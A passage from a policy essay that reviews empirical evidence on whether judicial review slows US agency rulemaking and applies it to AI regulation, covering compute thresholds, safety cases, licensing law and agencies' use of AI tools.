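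The Yackees reasoned that if the thesis was right, the department should afterwards have issued fewer rules, dropped more proposals, taken longer to finish the rest and made more policy informally.

| Interior Department | Up to 1975 | 1976 to 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals per year | 72 | 111 |
| Final rules per year | 62 | 94 |
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Final rules issued within 200 days of the proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
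| Final rules issued within one year of the proposal | about 90% | about 65% |

The yearly averages start in 1955. Before then the department claimed that most of its work was exempt from notice and comment, and it seldom used the procedure.

The department's output of final rules rose by about half, but most of the increase came from one agency. The Fish and Wildlife Service went from about 16 rules a year to 44, largely because the Endangered Species Act of 1973 gave it the job of deciding which species to protect. Output in the rest of the department rose 9 percent, from about 46 rules a year to 50. Part of that rise came from new offices, including a surface-mining regulator that averaged nearly ten rules a year. The Bureau of Mines almost stopped writing rules after the department moved its safety work to another agency. The number of rules seems to depend on what Congress and the department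 ask each agency to do, and swings this large could easily hide a moderate effect of court review.

The share of proposals that became final hardly changed. It fell clearly only at the Bureau of Indian Affairs, from 89 to 78 percent. However, an agency that expects trouble may never publish its proposal, and the Yackees acknowledge that they could not test for this.

The waiting times are the best evidence for the thesis. Before 1976 the Interior Department finished about 90 percent of its successful proposals within a year, and afterwards it needed about two years to finish the same share. To judge whether that was too slow, the Yackees used a benchmark from McGarity, who had written that Federal Trade Commission rules took one to two years in the 1960s and that an average rule might later take five. Only 17 Interior rules took five years or more, and none took ten. The Yackees concluded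 that rulemaking had slowed but that few rules could be called ossified.

They also found that agencies explained their rules at much greater length than before. The average National Park Service proposal grew from 1,161 words to 3,206, and the average final rule from 849 to 4,014. In 1959 the Service could issue a rule after stating only that it had considered all relevant matters. Its 1986 rule on signs and structures in Lafayette Park, in Washington, came with nearly 6,000 words on the public comments and another 6,000 on the rule's history and justification. The Yackees think the public may have gained enough from this openness to justify the wait, though McGarity complains about such long explanations.

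To measure informal policymaking, the Yackees counted the department's news releases, legal opinions, decisions in individual cases, orders from the Secretary, and regulations issued without public comment. None of the counts showed a lasting rise after 1975. The Yackees call this test preliminary because agencies have many other informal channels and nobody keeps a list of them.

### Studies of the whole government and of the states

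Since the early 1980s, federal agencies have reported their planned and pending rules twice a year in the Unified Agenda. It provides dates for rules across the whole government, but it begins too late to show what rulemaking was like before hard look review. Researchers who use it have therefore compared rules that must go through extra procedures with rules that don't have to.

Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, tested whether four procedural constraints slow rulemaking, using data on every active rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006. The constraints included White House review and the analysis of effects on small businesses that the Regulatory Flexibility Act requires. The timing analysis covered 14,495 rules that agencies began between 1988 and 2006, according to law professor Cary Coglianese's essay *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory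 Review, 2012). Yackee and Yackee controlled for other influences, such as budgets and deadlines, and found that all four constraints were associated with faster rulemaking. For White House review, this association held for the great majority of rules, which agencies finished within 21 months. Among the few that took longer, review was associated with additional delay.

The Yackees suspect that agencies give more attention to a rule that the White House will examine. Alternatively, officials may already have been hurrying the rules they cared about, and those rules may have been the ones that attracted review. Either way, the review itself could still take time, but the agency's extra effort would more than make up for it. Deadlines and larger departmental budgets were also associated with faster rules. If those associations are causal, Congress could speed up an AI regulator by giving it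 a deadline and enough staff, whatever it did about judicial review.

A more basic limit of the study as evidence about courts is that the constraints it compared came from Congress and the President. Agencies have to account for a possible lawsuit over almost any binding federal rule, whether or not the White House reviews it, so the comparison does not measure the effect of judicial review. The study weakens the general claim that procedure slows agencies, but it does not test whether courts do.

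Coglianese's essay describes two other studies with similar results. In 1992, Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong examined 150 EPA rules and found almost no relation between White House review and how long a rule took. Ten years later, Stuart Shapiro matched states with heavier procedures to states with lighter ones and found that party politics affected the pace of rulemaking but procedures did not.

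O'Connell (2007), in *Political Cycles of Rulemaking*, analysed Unified Agenda reports from 1983 to 2003 and concluded that the administrative state was not significantly ossified. Nine of the ten agencies she examined closely took less than two years on average to complete their rules. She also found that, over time, agencies issued more rules without first asking for comments. Skipping the comment period saves time, so average completion times could be short even if agencies were avoiding the ordinary procedure because it was burdensome.

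Page counts are even less informative. An article published by the Cato Institute in 2008 reports that the Code of Federal Regulations, which collects the binding rules in force, had grown about fivefold since 1946, and that the 2006 edition was over 30 percent longer than the 1980 one. The author takes this as a sign that procedures have not hindered regulation. But the Code keeps every rule until an agency repeals it, and part of McGarity's complaint is that agencies leave old rules alone. The Code could therefore be growing because agencies add rules easily or because they never remove old ones.

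The newest of these studies, *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2024), surveyed 1,460 agency leaders from all 50 states, where agencies face many of the same constraints as federal ones. The answers suggest that state agencies issue many rules and do so quickly, and the Yackees found reason to doubt that procedural constraints cause ossification there. The survey is useful because people who run agencies would know about work that never reaches a public register. Still, leaders may be reluctant to describe their own agencies as slow, and most have never run the same agency under lighter review.

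### Pierce's reply

Pierce answered the Interior study in the same issue of the George Washington Law Review. He praised the data and said that the Yackees had candidly acknowledged every limitation he raised. But he argued that they had tested a broader thesis than his, and that their results therefore did not contradict his.

Pierce objected first that they had started measuring too late in the process. An agency has to do much of its work before it publishes a proposal, because of what courts require the proposal to contain. Pierce relied on a 2011 study by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. On average, the EPA spent 4 years on a rule before the proposal and 1.5 years after it. The agency then often kept changing the rule for years in response to petitions and lawsuits.

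Pierce used these averages to estimate how long the Interior rules had really taken. The whole process at the EPA lasted 5.5 years, or about 3.7 times the 1.5 years that a researcher could see in the Federal Register. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a rule with a visible period of two years would have taken

2 × (4 + 1.5) / 1.5 ≈ 7.3 years

in all. He concluded that the Yackees should have found that most rules were complete within six to eight years, not within two.

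Pierce's multiplication is correct, but two years was close to the upper end of the Interior figures. In the later period, the department finished about 65 percent of its rules within one year of the proposal. With Pierce's ratio, those rules would have taken less than 3.7 years in all, and the 40 percent finished within 200 days would have taken at most about two. The ratio may not apply to Interior's rules, because emission limits for toxic chemicals require a great deal of engineering and health data, while many Interior rules concerned such things as hunting seasons or grazing. Pierce's estimate is more plausible for an AI regulator's testing rule, which would need technical work like the EPA's, than for most of the rules he applied it to.

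The objection is still a good one, because if courts insist on nearly finished proposals, agencies will move work from after the proposal to before it. The time from proposal to final rule could then shrink even as the whole process gets longer. The Yackees partly dealt with this in their 2010 study by also timing rules from the "advance notice" that agencies can publish before a proposal, and the results held up, according to The Regulatory Review. But agencies issue such notices for only some rules, and may have been working for years by then. No one has measured how long agencies spent preparing proposals in the 1950s. The EPA's four years show that preparation is slow, but not that it has become slower or that courts are responsible.

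Pierce next objected that the average mostly reflected routine rules. Agencies issue thousands of rules a year, so even if each of the hundred or so major ones took a decade, the average would barely change. The Yackees partly answered this objection too. They report in a footnote that, in their 2010 study, rules that agencies had labelled economically significant were no more likely to be delayed. But that analysis also counted time only from the proposal, so it does not answer Pierce's two objections together. A major rule could spend many years in preparation and then move from proposal to final rule as fast as any other.

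He also thought 1975 was the wrong place to divide the data. In the early 1970s, appeals courts were making some agencies hold oral hearings with evidence and witnesses before issuing a rule. The Supreme Court ended this in *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway* (1973) and *Vermont Yankee* (1978). It left in place hard look review, which appeals courts had also been practising since before 1975. On this account, the Yackees' later period began just as one burden was lifting, so both periods in their comparison mixed heavy and light review.

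The Yackees took their date from supporters of the thesis, including McGarity and, for car safety, Mashaw and Harfst. The objection is also hard to reconcile with the results. Pierce describes the change in speed at Interior as relatively small, but the share of rules it finished within 200 days fell by half. If courts were on balance becoming less demanding, something else must have caused that slowdown. One possible cause is White House review, which began in a weak form under President Nixon and grew under each of the next three presidents.

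Pierce proposed other ways to test the thesis. One was to compare rulemaking before and after 1906, when Congress first combined compulsory procedures with judicial review. His steamboat example comes from the earlier period. He also suggested studying the 2008 financial rescue, in which the Treasury and the Federal Reserve found old statutory powers with no set procedure or judicial review. The rescue shows how fast officials can act without either, but they were rescuing markets in an emergency, not writing general rules.

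He also suggested that researchers use Congress's deadlines to decide how long is too long. One study found that the EPA had met only 17 percent of 328 deadlines for rules under the Clean Air Act. A missed deadline can mean that the agency was slow or that Congress was unrealistic. The Yackees cite the surface-mining office as an agency that Congress gave far too little time to produce a complicated scheme.

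### Rules with high stakes

Pierce conceded that supporters of the narrower thesis also lacked systematic evidence. Most studies of economically significant rules had covered only one or a few rules, and he called the lack of a large study a major gap. Some later work and some details of the Interior study help fill that gap.

Within Interior, the contested and scientific rules did take longer. The Fish and Wildlife Service finished nearly all its other rules within a year even after 1975, but it finished fewer than 60 percent of its endangered species rules in that time and about 85 percent within two years. The surface-mining office expected to be sued over nearly everything it did, and states, mining companies and environmental groups all sued it repeatedly, mostly without success. It still issued 60 percent of its rules within a year of the proposal and over 90 percent within two. Those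 times leave out any delay from court orders that suspended a rule after it was final.

Delays are longest in workplace safety. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) reports that the OSHA rules completed in 2015 and 2016 took more than 12 years on average. Public Citizen is an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, and OSHA completes so few major rules that one very slow rule can raise the average considerably. The group blames cost-benefit analysis, long reviews inside government and extra rounds of comment, among other causes. Fear of the courts may cause some of these, as McGarity would argue, but the average doesn't measure its effect.

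*Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review* (Carrigan and Mills 2019) is unusual in studying only economically significant rules and in following them into court. Carrigan and Mills looked at rules proposed between 2007 and 2010 and used the job titles of each rule's listed contacts to infer which kinds of staff had been closely involved. They measured each rule's duration from when the agency sent its proposal to the White House for review, a slightly earlier starting point than in most studies. Involving one more kind of staff, such as economists or lawyers, was associated with a drop of over 30 percent in the number of days a rule took.

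Carrigan and Mills distinguish between agencies that bring lawyers, economists and scientists together at the start and agencies in which one office writes the rule and circulates it for approval. The first kind tended to issue rules faster. This result qualifies Seidenfeld's complaint that review by many kinds of expert delays rules. Part of the delay that critics attribute to outside pressure may therefore depend on how an agency arranges its own work.

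The faster rules did worse in court, though. When a rule was finished faster by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, a court was more than 7 percentage points more likely to set aside at least part of it. The ossification argument depends on such a link, because agencies have a reason to over-prepare only if preparation helps them win. Defenders of close review can also cite the finding, since courts may be catching mistakes that hurried agencies made. An agency might also rush a rule for political reasons and defend it badly later, in which case haste would be a sign of the weakness rather than its cause. For a regulator choosing how fast to issue a safety test, the figures suggest that speed comes with a modest increase in legal risk.

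### What happens after an agency loses

The ossification argument also assumes that losing in court is expensive. In *Ossification Revisited* (2000), Jordan tested this by following every rule that the D.C. Circuit sent back to an agency between 1985 and 1995. As Yackee and Yackee summarise his results, there were 61 such cases, and in only five did the agency fail to recover at least part of its policy. Agencies often succeeded fairly quickly by explaining the same rule again. (The Regulatory Review gives the number of cases as 71.)

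Judge Patricia Wald, who sat on the D.C. Circuit, gave a similar account. By her count, the court was sending back about 22 percent of the agency decisions challenged before it, a much lower loss rate for agencies than Pierce had reported for the mid-1980s. Often the agency then had to do little more than repair its stated reasons. She thought many of the problems came from officials who could not explain their actions in simple English.

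Jordan's result counts against the idea that losing in court usually destroys years of an agency's work. It is weaker evidence about how much work agencies do to avoid losing. An agency that has already compiled a record of thousands of pages can probably find in it the explanation the court wants, so repairing a rule may be easy because the agency prepared so thoroughly. His sample also contains only rules that agencies were willing to issue.

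Recovery also does not mean that the rule improved, because Jordan measured whether agencies reached their goals, not whether the rules worked better afterwards. If an agency got its policy back mainly by explaining it better, the court put little burden on the agency and changed little, though the public received a clearer account of the decision, which has some value.

Wagner, in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* (2012), found much less recovery. She went back to the 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution and examined those that had gone to court. Courts had ruled on only 8 percent of the 90, or about seven rules. People in government and the press had said for years, mostly from anecdote, that challengers sued over more than 80 percent of EPA rules. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because Wagner's leaves out suits that ended before judgment.

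Public interest groups won nearly all of the cases they brought, but the victories had little effect. The EPA had not issued new versions of most of the rules the courts cancelled, and it either ignored the opinions or read them narrowly. So the EPA was often left without a working policy, whereas the agencies Jordan studied usually had one again before long.

The difference probably comes from why the agencies lost and what they wanted. An agency that lost because it failed to explain a rule it believes in has good reason to supply the explanation. The groups in Wagner's cases had shown that the EPA had departed from basic terms of the Clean Air Act, which a better explanation could not fix. To comply, the EPA would have had to write different rules, probably against the wishes of the industries it regulated. Similarly, an AI regulator that lost because it had overlooked a comment about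 its safety test could likely restore the test, but if it lost because the test was weaker than the statute required, developers might face no test for years.

Wagner raises another problem that no measure of speed would detect. Industry took a far larger part in these rulemakings than public interest groups did, and for most of the rules the EPA dealt only with the companies it was regulating. A company that can credibly threaten a long lawsuit can influence what a rule says, and the agency may weaken the rule before it publishes anything. The weaker rule would then appear on time and go unchallenged.

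### What nobody has measured

The largest gap concerns rules that agencies never proposed. McGarity told the Yackees over dinner that they had made the wrong comparison. He took the thesis to mean that rulemaking is worse than it should be, not worse than it was, so the later rules should be compared with those that agencies would have written without the constraints. The Yackees doubt that anyone could test this version. They did compare Interior's output with an index of public opinion, which showed Americans growing more conservative about government during the 1970s. They took this as a sign that the public was not demanding many more rules. But the index measures general attitudes to government, so it cannot show whether a particular hazard needed a rule and did not get one.

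These studies also provide little evidence about how long agencies leave outdated rules in force. The Yackees' Interior data include amendments to existing rules, but only those the department proposed, and they measure time only from the proposal. A rule that everyone knows is obsolete but nobody tries to change would not appear in the data. This omission may matter more than any other for an AI regulator. The agency could finish its first safety test within two years of proposing it, but not begin to replace it until long after it had become useless.

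Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much rulemaking delay comes from courts. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) notes that most causes of delay operate out of public view, and that collecting the data from across the government would be daunting even if they did not. White House review, for example, is hard to measure. The Yackees calculated that it took an average of 44 days per proposal under President Reagan and 48 under the first President Bush, but those figures leave out any informal involvement before the formal review and the time an agency spends preparing for questions. The time spent preparing for a lawsuit is just as hard to count, and much of that work is the same as preparing for White House review.

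Agencies sometimes delay rules deliberately. Rachel Augustine Potter's *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017), which uses data on more than 11,000 rules from 150 bureaus, argues that agencies time their rules to weaken oversight by Congress, the President and the courts. They hurry to finish a rule while the political climate is favourable and otherwise wait for it to improve. If a regulator holds back a rule because it expects hostile judges, the courts have contributed to the delay, but mainly because of who the judges are.

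Interviews can reveal causes of delay that can't be seen in the published dates. The Yackees interviewed 11 Interior officials in 2010, and several named the department's own lawyers as one of the main sources of delay. Some rule writers thought of the Solicitor's Office as a "black hole" in which a draft could disappear for months or years. The lawyers put lawsuits ahead of reviewing drafts, so court cases slowed down unrelated rules. But a wildlife official said that endangered species rules with a court-ordered deadline went to the front of the queue. Litigation was therefore delaying some of the department's rules and speeding up others, and a study that compared average durations would have measured only the net effect.

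## Whether the pace of AI makes regulatory delay more costly

Even a small delay from court review could matter more for AI than it did for steamboat boilers or toxic air pollution, because AI changes much faster. A late rule leaves the public unprotected while officials work on it. A rule issued on time can also stop covering the danger that prompted it if developers change how they build models.

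When a hazard stays the same, the harm from delaying a rule is roughly the yearly harm multiplied by the years of delay. Congress took fourteen years to replace its 1838 steamboat law, but boilers were still bursting for much the same reasons in 1852, so the new requirements worked. Likewise, the EPA's evidence that asbestos causes disease was just as strong after ten years of preparation.

Delaying regulation is more harmful for AI than for other technologies if the yearly harm grows as models become more capable, or if some of the harm is irreversible. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall the copies. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that governments have usually acted after a catastrophe and that with AI this may be too late. Their argument depends on a forecast of harm as well as on the speed of AI progress,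 so someone who expects advanced models to cause only modest, repairable harm has little reason to think delay especially harmful.

Speed also makes an early rule less valuable. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) accepts the ossification thesis but concludes that legislators should rarely write rules for particular technologies. He thinks that regulators have to guess where a technology is going, and that premature rules lock in early designs and protect established firms. He would rely instead on old general duties, such as liability for causing injury, which judges can apply to new products case by case. This approach works well for harms that a court can remedy afterwards, such as a chatbot's false statement about a named person, but badly for harms too large for the developer to pay for.

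### How quickly a compute threshold goes stale

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers models that developers train with more than 10^26 operations. A number like this is easy to check, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into one scale of capability, C, and related it to training computation, F:

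C = k log F + b

Among frontier models, the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of about 6. That factor is exp(0.297 / 0.168), where 0.297 is the yearly rise in b, which measures the quality of the algorithms, and 0.168 is the average of k, which measures how much capability rises with more computation.

Suppose that rate continues. The EPA took 1.5 years on average to turn a proposed rule on toxic air pollution into a final one, and the SAFE AI draft, a proposal for federal legislation, has an 18-month start date. After 1.5 years, a developer could match a 10^26 model with about 15 times less computation, or roughly 7 × 10^24 operations. After 5.5 years, the EPA's average for the whole process, it would need about 19,000 times less. The second figure is an extrapolation, and it depends heavily on the assumed rate:

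| Yearly gain in efficiency | Reduction after 1.5 years | Reduction after 5.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| 2 times | 3 times | 45 times |
| 6 times | 15 times | 19,000 times |
| 50 times | 350 times | 2.2 billion times |

The first and last rows use the ends of Ho and colleagues' range, which is wide mainly because they could estimate k from only three families of models, all versions of Meta's LLaMA. This arithmetic can mislead badly over long periods. The last row, for example, implies that an ordinary graphics card could train the equivalent of a 10^26 model in an hour or two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a narrower range of 2 to 6 times a year, from a 2024 study.

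Another reason the 19,000 figure is probably too high is that Ho and colleagues assumed better algorithms save the same proportion of computation at every scale. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little or even hurt in small training runs and help more as runs grow. Methods that save a lot of computation in a run of 10^26 operations might save much less in one of 10^22. But Ho and colleagues left out distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output. A distilled model can reach a given capability with less computation in its own training run, so a threshold that counts only that run could become outdated faster than their estimate implies.

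An outdated computation threshold may still cover the most advanced models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If developers always built their best models with their largest runs, a fixed threshold would keep covering them. It would fail sooner if legislators wanted to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, because models trained with less computation would acquire that ability and fall below the threshold.

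Recent evidence suggests that a threshold of 10^26 training operations already misses some frontier models. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, this total includes the later stages of training. One reply there noted that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the threshold. If so, a single developer could have leading models on both sides of the threshold.

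According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company called the 10^26 FLOPs threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53 and has recommended lowering it to 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the advice more credible, although a lower threshold could also burden smaller rivals.

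If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, it would offset a tenfold cut in the threshold in log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.3 years. An agency that took 18 months to adopt 10^25 would therefore finish after the cut had already been offset. At twofold a year, the offset would take a little over three years, and an ordinary rulemaking could keep up.

California legislators wrote the threshold into the statute and only they can change it, so courts did not cause the problem there. A federal agency with power to set its own threshold would have to go through notice and comment to change it, but it could cite Kaplan's figures as a reason and would have a fairly simple case to defend. Judicial review might slow the revision, but notice and comment, and the time officials take to begin it, could cause as much delay.

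### Stating duties instead of numbers

Regulators can avoid some of this by writing rules that state what developers must achieve. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a high-level principle, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, with a specific rule, such as a duty to train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The specific rule tells developers exactly what to do and is easier to enforce. But it would still require that training method after developers had found a better one, and firms might satisfy the wording without making their models safer.

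Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles and adding specific rules as knowledge improves, while regulators closely monitor how developers comply. The proposal assumes that developers know more than officials about how to make models safe but have incentives that differ from the public's. It also assumes that officials can judge a company's safety practices better than they can prescribe them. If that last assumption is wrong, a principle may stay up to date without restraining developers.

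A safety case gives officials something definite to judge. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes it, and a reviewer starts by assuming the system is unsafe. In the paper's example, the developer has to show that the yearly chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million. The developer argues that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such harm, citing test results and outside experts' attempts to misuse the model.

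The example also has an expiry condition. The developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and for additional training that uses more than 10 percent of the original computation. Once the model exceeds those allowances, the developer must write a new case. A similar condition in the imagined AI regulator's rule would force developers to replace outdated tests without a new rulemaking.

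Safety cases have long been used in industries such as energy and petrochemicals. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following fixed design rules made developers think about safety as a whole. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge there is little direct evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do. Critics say safety cases can give false assurance because a bad one is hard to detect. A reviewer would need considerable skill to know whether the tests could support a claimed risk of one in ten million, and an understaffed agency might approve most of what it received.

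Duties of this kind also do not specify which developers must comply. A law can require safety cases but apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, leaving models below that threshold uncovered. Legislators could instead cover any system that is as capable as the most advanced ones, much as Schuett and colleagues define frontier AI. Such a definition would adjust as the technology advances, but a developer might not know whether it applied until it had trained and tested the model.

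Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations does not. But it does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a limit based on loss alone would become outdated as developers improved that stage.

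### How broad duties fare in court

A broad duty is usually easier for an agency to adopt than a numerical threshold. A developer can ask why the agency chose 10^26 rather than twice that, and the agency has to answer from the administrative record. Judges often tolerate a somewhat arbitrary line if it falls in a reasonable range, particularly when it depends on scientific prediction, as in *Baltimore Gas*. But if Kaplan's figures were in the record, an agency that kept 10^26 would have to explain why it left out frontier models. A developer above the line could object that the rule didn't cover an equally capable competitor, and a safety group could object that the agency's explanation ran counter to the evidence, one of the four faults listed in *State Farm*.

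The wording of the statute matters too. Goodwin and Holm found that agencies usually win when courts decide that Congress has left them discretion, so a phrase such as "adequate safety measures" could help a regulator. Under the major questions doctrine, however, courts require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the phrase "best system of emission reduction" did not let the agency push power companies from coal towards other sources of energy.

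Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to a licensing scheme for AI. They think the statute must make clear that the agency may restrict the release of models, but need not list every measure in advance. Congress would therefore do best to grant that power explicitly while keeping the safety standard broad, since a statute that was vague about both would be the easiest to attack.

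Applying a broad duty to a particular model is harder to defend. Mark and Scher note that the regulator would have to apply its criteria consistently and give a reasonable basis for finding that a model had failed them. Officials applying a numerical test can point to the score, but under a duty to be "safe and secure", a developer can argue that it had no fair warning of what the agency wanted, or that the agency had accepted weaker evidence from another developer.

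Licensing also raises a First Amendment problem. If courts treated releasing a model as protected speech, and a license as a restraint on it, the scheme would ordinarily need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and the government would have to justify each refusal. Courts might require less if licensing did not depend on what a model expresses. Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably does not protect model weights, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. A very broad standard is therefore risky for a licensing agency, and Congress might not be able to remove judicial review.

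Broad duties would probably survive judicial review better than numerical thresholds when an agency adopts them, but worse when it enforces them, so more of the litigation would concern orders about individual models. If an agency loses such a case, only one model is freed from an order and the duty stays in force, whereas a court that strikes down a general threshold may remove every developer's obligations. Courts were also more tolerant of NHTSA's recalls than of its general rules for cars. However, a dispute over a single release is more urgent, because a court that suspends an agency's refusal to allow the release for six months may let the developer publish a model that nobody can recall.

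### AI in rulemaking and in court

Regulators can also use AI to write and revise rules faster. Cary Coglianese told a panel that agencies have used it for years to sort the thousands of public comments that some proposals attract, which contractors once did by photocopying and clipping paper (Government Executive, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*). The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the second Trump administration set up to cut spending and regulation, proposed using AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026, and promised to save 93 percent of the staff hours.

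According to Ascher and Lewis in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, the plan would have given a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. They argue that approving a model's output with so little thought would violate the duty to consider the evidence and the comments. Agencies that rely on mathematical models already have to explain their assumptions and methods. Ascher and Lewis say an agency that relied on a language model would likewise have to explain how it chose and prompted the model and why it trusted the results.

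Two federal court decisions in 2026 show what can go wrong. One, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, decided in May, concerned more than 1,400 grants that DOGE staff had canceled using ChatGPT's answers. The staff had given ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked whether each related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion. ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the massacre of Black Americans at Colfax, Louisiana, because the event had affected Black civil rights.

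The government said the exchange with ChatGPT had only provided context. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) recounts that the court replied that officials had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the classifications were the government's own. The court held the cancellations unconstitutional because they punished disfavoured ideas and discriminated by race and other protected traits. The saved exchange helped the challengers because it recorded the reason for each cancellation much more bluntly than an official letter would have.

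In the second case, the Department of Health and Human Services had changed the conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy, and a judge suspended the changes as "likely arbitrary and capricious", according to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026). Of seven articles the department cited, two appeared not to exist and three others were not in the journals named. The judge called such errors a hallmark of AI-generated citations, but the legal fault was a lack of evidence, so the ruling would also have made sense if a careless employee had invented the references.

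Both cases involved grants, so they don't settle how courts will treat a full rulemaking in which officials used AI and checked its work. They suggest that judges will apply the usual tests and hold the agency responsible for whatever it adopts. An agency can avoid false citations by checking them, which software can largely do. At the panel, Lauren McFerran, who heads a technology institute at the labour federation AFL-CIO, raised the harder problem that if officials cannot say how a system reached its conclusion, a court may doubt that the agency reasoned its way to the decision. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports a similar warning from former federal officials that courts may overturn actions agencies took with AI's help.

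Challengers have the same tools, so a developer could submit hundreds of technical objections, each specific enough to need an answer. The firms that an AI regulator oversees also build the best tools for writing them. The agency could use AI to group repeated points and check that each one had a reply, which might have caught the comment that the EPA failed to answer in *Ohio*. But to answer that comment well, the EPA would have had to work out whether its emissions controls still made sense if they applied to fewer states. AI could help with that calculation too, although officials would have to understand it well enough to defend it.

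Some delays would remain even if drafting took no time. Mark and Scher allow up to 90 days for the White House to review a proposal, 30 to 60 days for ordinary public comment and up to 90 days for a second White House review. With a 60-day comment period, these steps could take 240 days, or about eight months. The Paperwork Reduction Act adds a separate approval process when an agency asks ten or more people the same questions. Mark and Scher say this takes up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. Some of that time can overlap with the rulemaking.

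DOGE's figure gives a rough upper limit on what AI could save. The EPA's 5.5 years come to 66 months. If eight of those months were fixed and AI cut the other 58 by 93 percent, the rule would take

8 + 0.07 × 58 ≈ 12 months.

The actual time saved would probably be much smaller, because DOGE promised fewer staff hours, not a faster process. Even after 12 months, a compute threshold would be out of date by a factor of six at Ho and colleagues' central estimate.

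Congress could shorten or waive the fixed waits without weakening judicial review, and Mark and Scher urge it to. Agencies can already skip public comment for "good cause", but courts read the exception narrowly. An appeals court accepted it for a 2003 rule on pilots' licenses that responded to the September 11 attacks. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a trial court blocked a federal mask mandate on public transport partly because the health agency had misused the exception. A regulator that used the exception to save time might therefore lose that time in court.

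If AI reduces the staff time and money needed to draft rules, it weakens the last step of the ossification argument, in which agencies short of both respond to close review by writing fewer rules. It does less to reduce the uncertainty earlier in the argument, because an agency still can't know which gap in its record a judge will consider serious. Judges may also come to expect long and careful records if these become easy to produce. Nobody has yet measured whether agencies that use AI write more rules or win more of their cases.

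An agency should save the most work when it revises an existing rule. Much of the EPA's work on air toxics went into collecting engineering and health data before it could propose anything. An AI regulator that had already defended one safety test could run it on each new model, record where the test stopped predicting harm, and use those results to justify a replacement. That would make outdated rules easier to fix, provided officials wanted to reopen them.

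## How regulators act when formal rules are slow

An agency that finds rulemaking too slow, or expects to lose in court, can influence companies by other means. It can publish guidance, bring a case against one firm to warn others, negotiate a voluntary commitment, or make a request backed by the implicit threat of using its powers. Critics of hard look review say it pushes agencies towards these methods. Courts review informal action less often than rules, so strict review of rules may leave officials with more unchecked discretion.

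That possibility is a problem for both sides of the dispute. People who want faster regulation would get it in a form that only cooperative firms would follow and that the next administration could drop without explanation. Judges would closely examine the one kind of decision that already comes with public notice, comments and written reasons, which would disappoint those who want courts to restrain officials.

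Suppose the imagined AI regulator drops its testing rule and instead telephones the five largest developers, asking each to run the test before its next release. The same department handles their export licenses, and all five agree. A court has no final decision to review, and none of the five wants to sue an agency whose goodwill it needs. A sixth developer may not know about the calls.

### Evidence from older agencies

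In his 2013 testimony, McGarity described "nonrule rulemaking", in which agencies put policy into guidance documents and technical manuals that fairly junior officials can often issue without public comment. He worried most about "interim final" rules, which an agency puts into effect at once by claiming an urgent need. The agency promises to consider comments later but never has to issue the final version, so it can leave the interim rule in place and hope that nobody sues. McGarity thought industry lost out too, since a company may not want to base a large investment on a document that an agency can easily withdraw.

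He supported this with examples, such as the auto safety agency's move to recalls, not counts. O'Connell found that agencies issued more rules over time without first asking for comments. This fits his account but does not show that courts were the reason.

Connor Raso studied agencies' guidance documents in *Strategic or Sincere?* (2010) and concluded that agencies did not commonly use guidance to avoid rulemaking. Such a study can include only what officials wrote down and acknowledged as guidance, so it would miss the telephone calls in the example.

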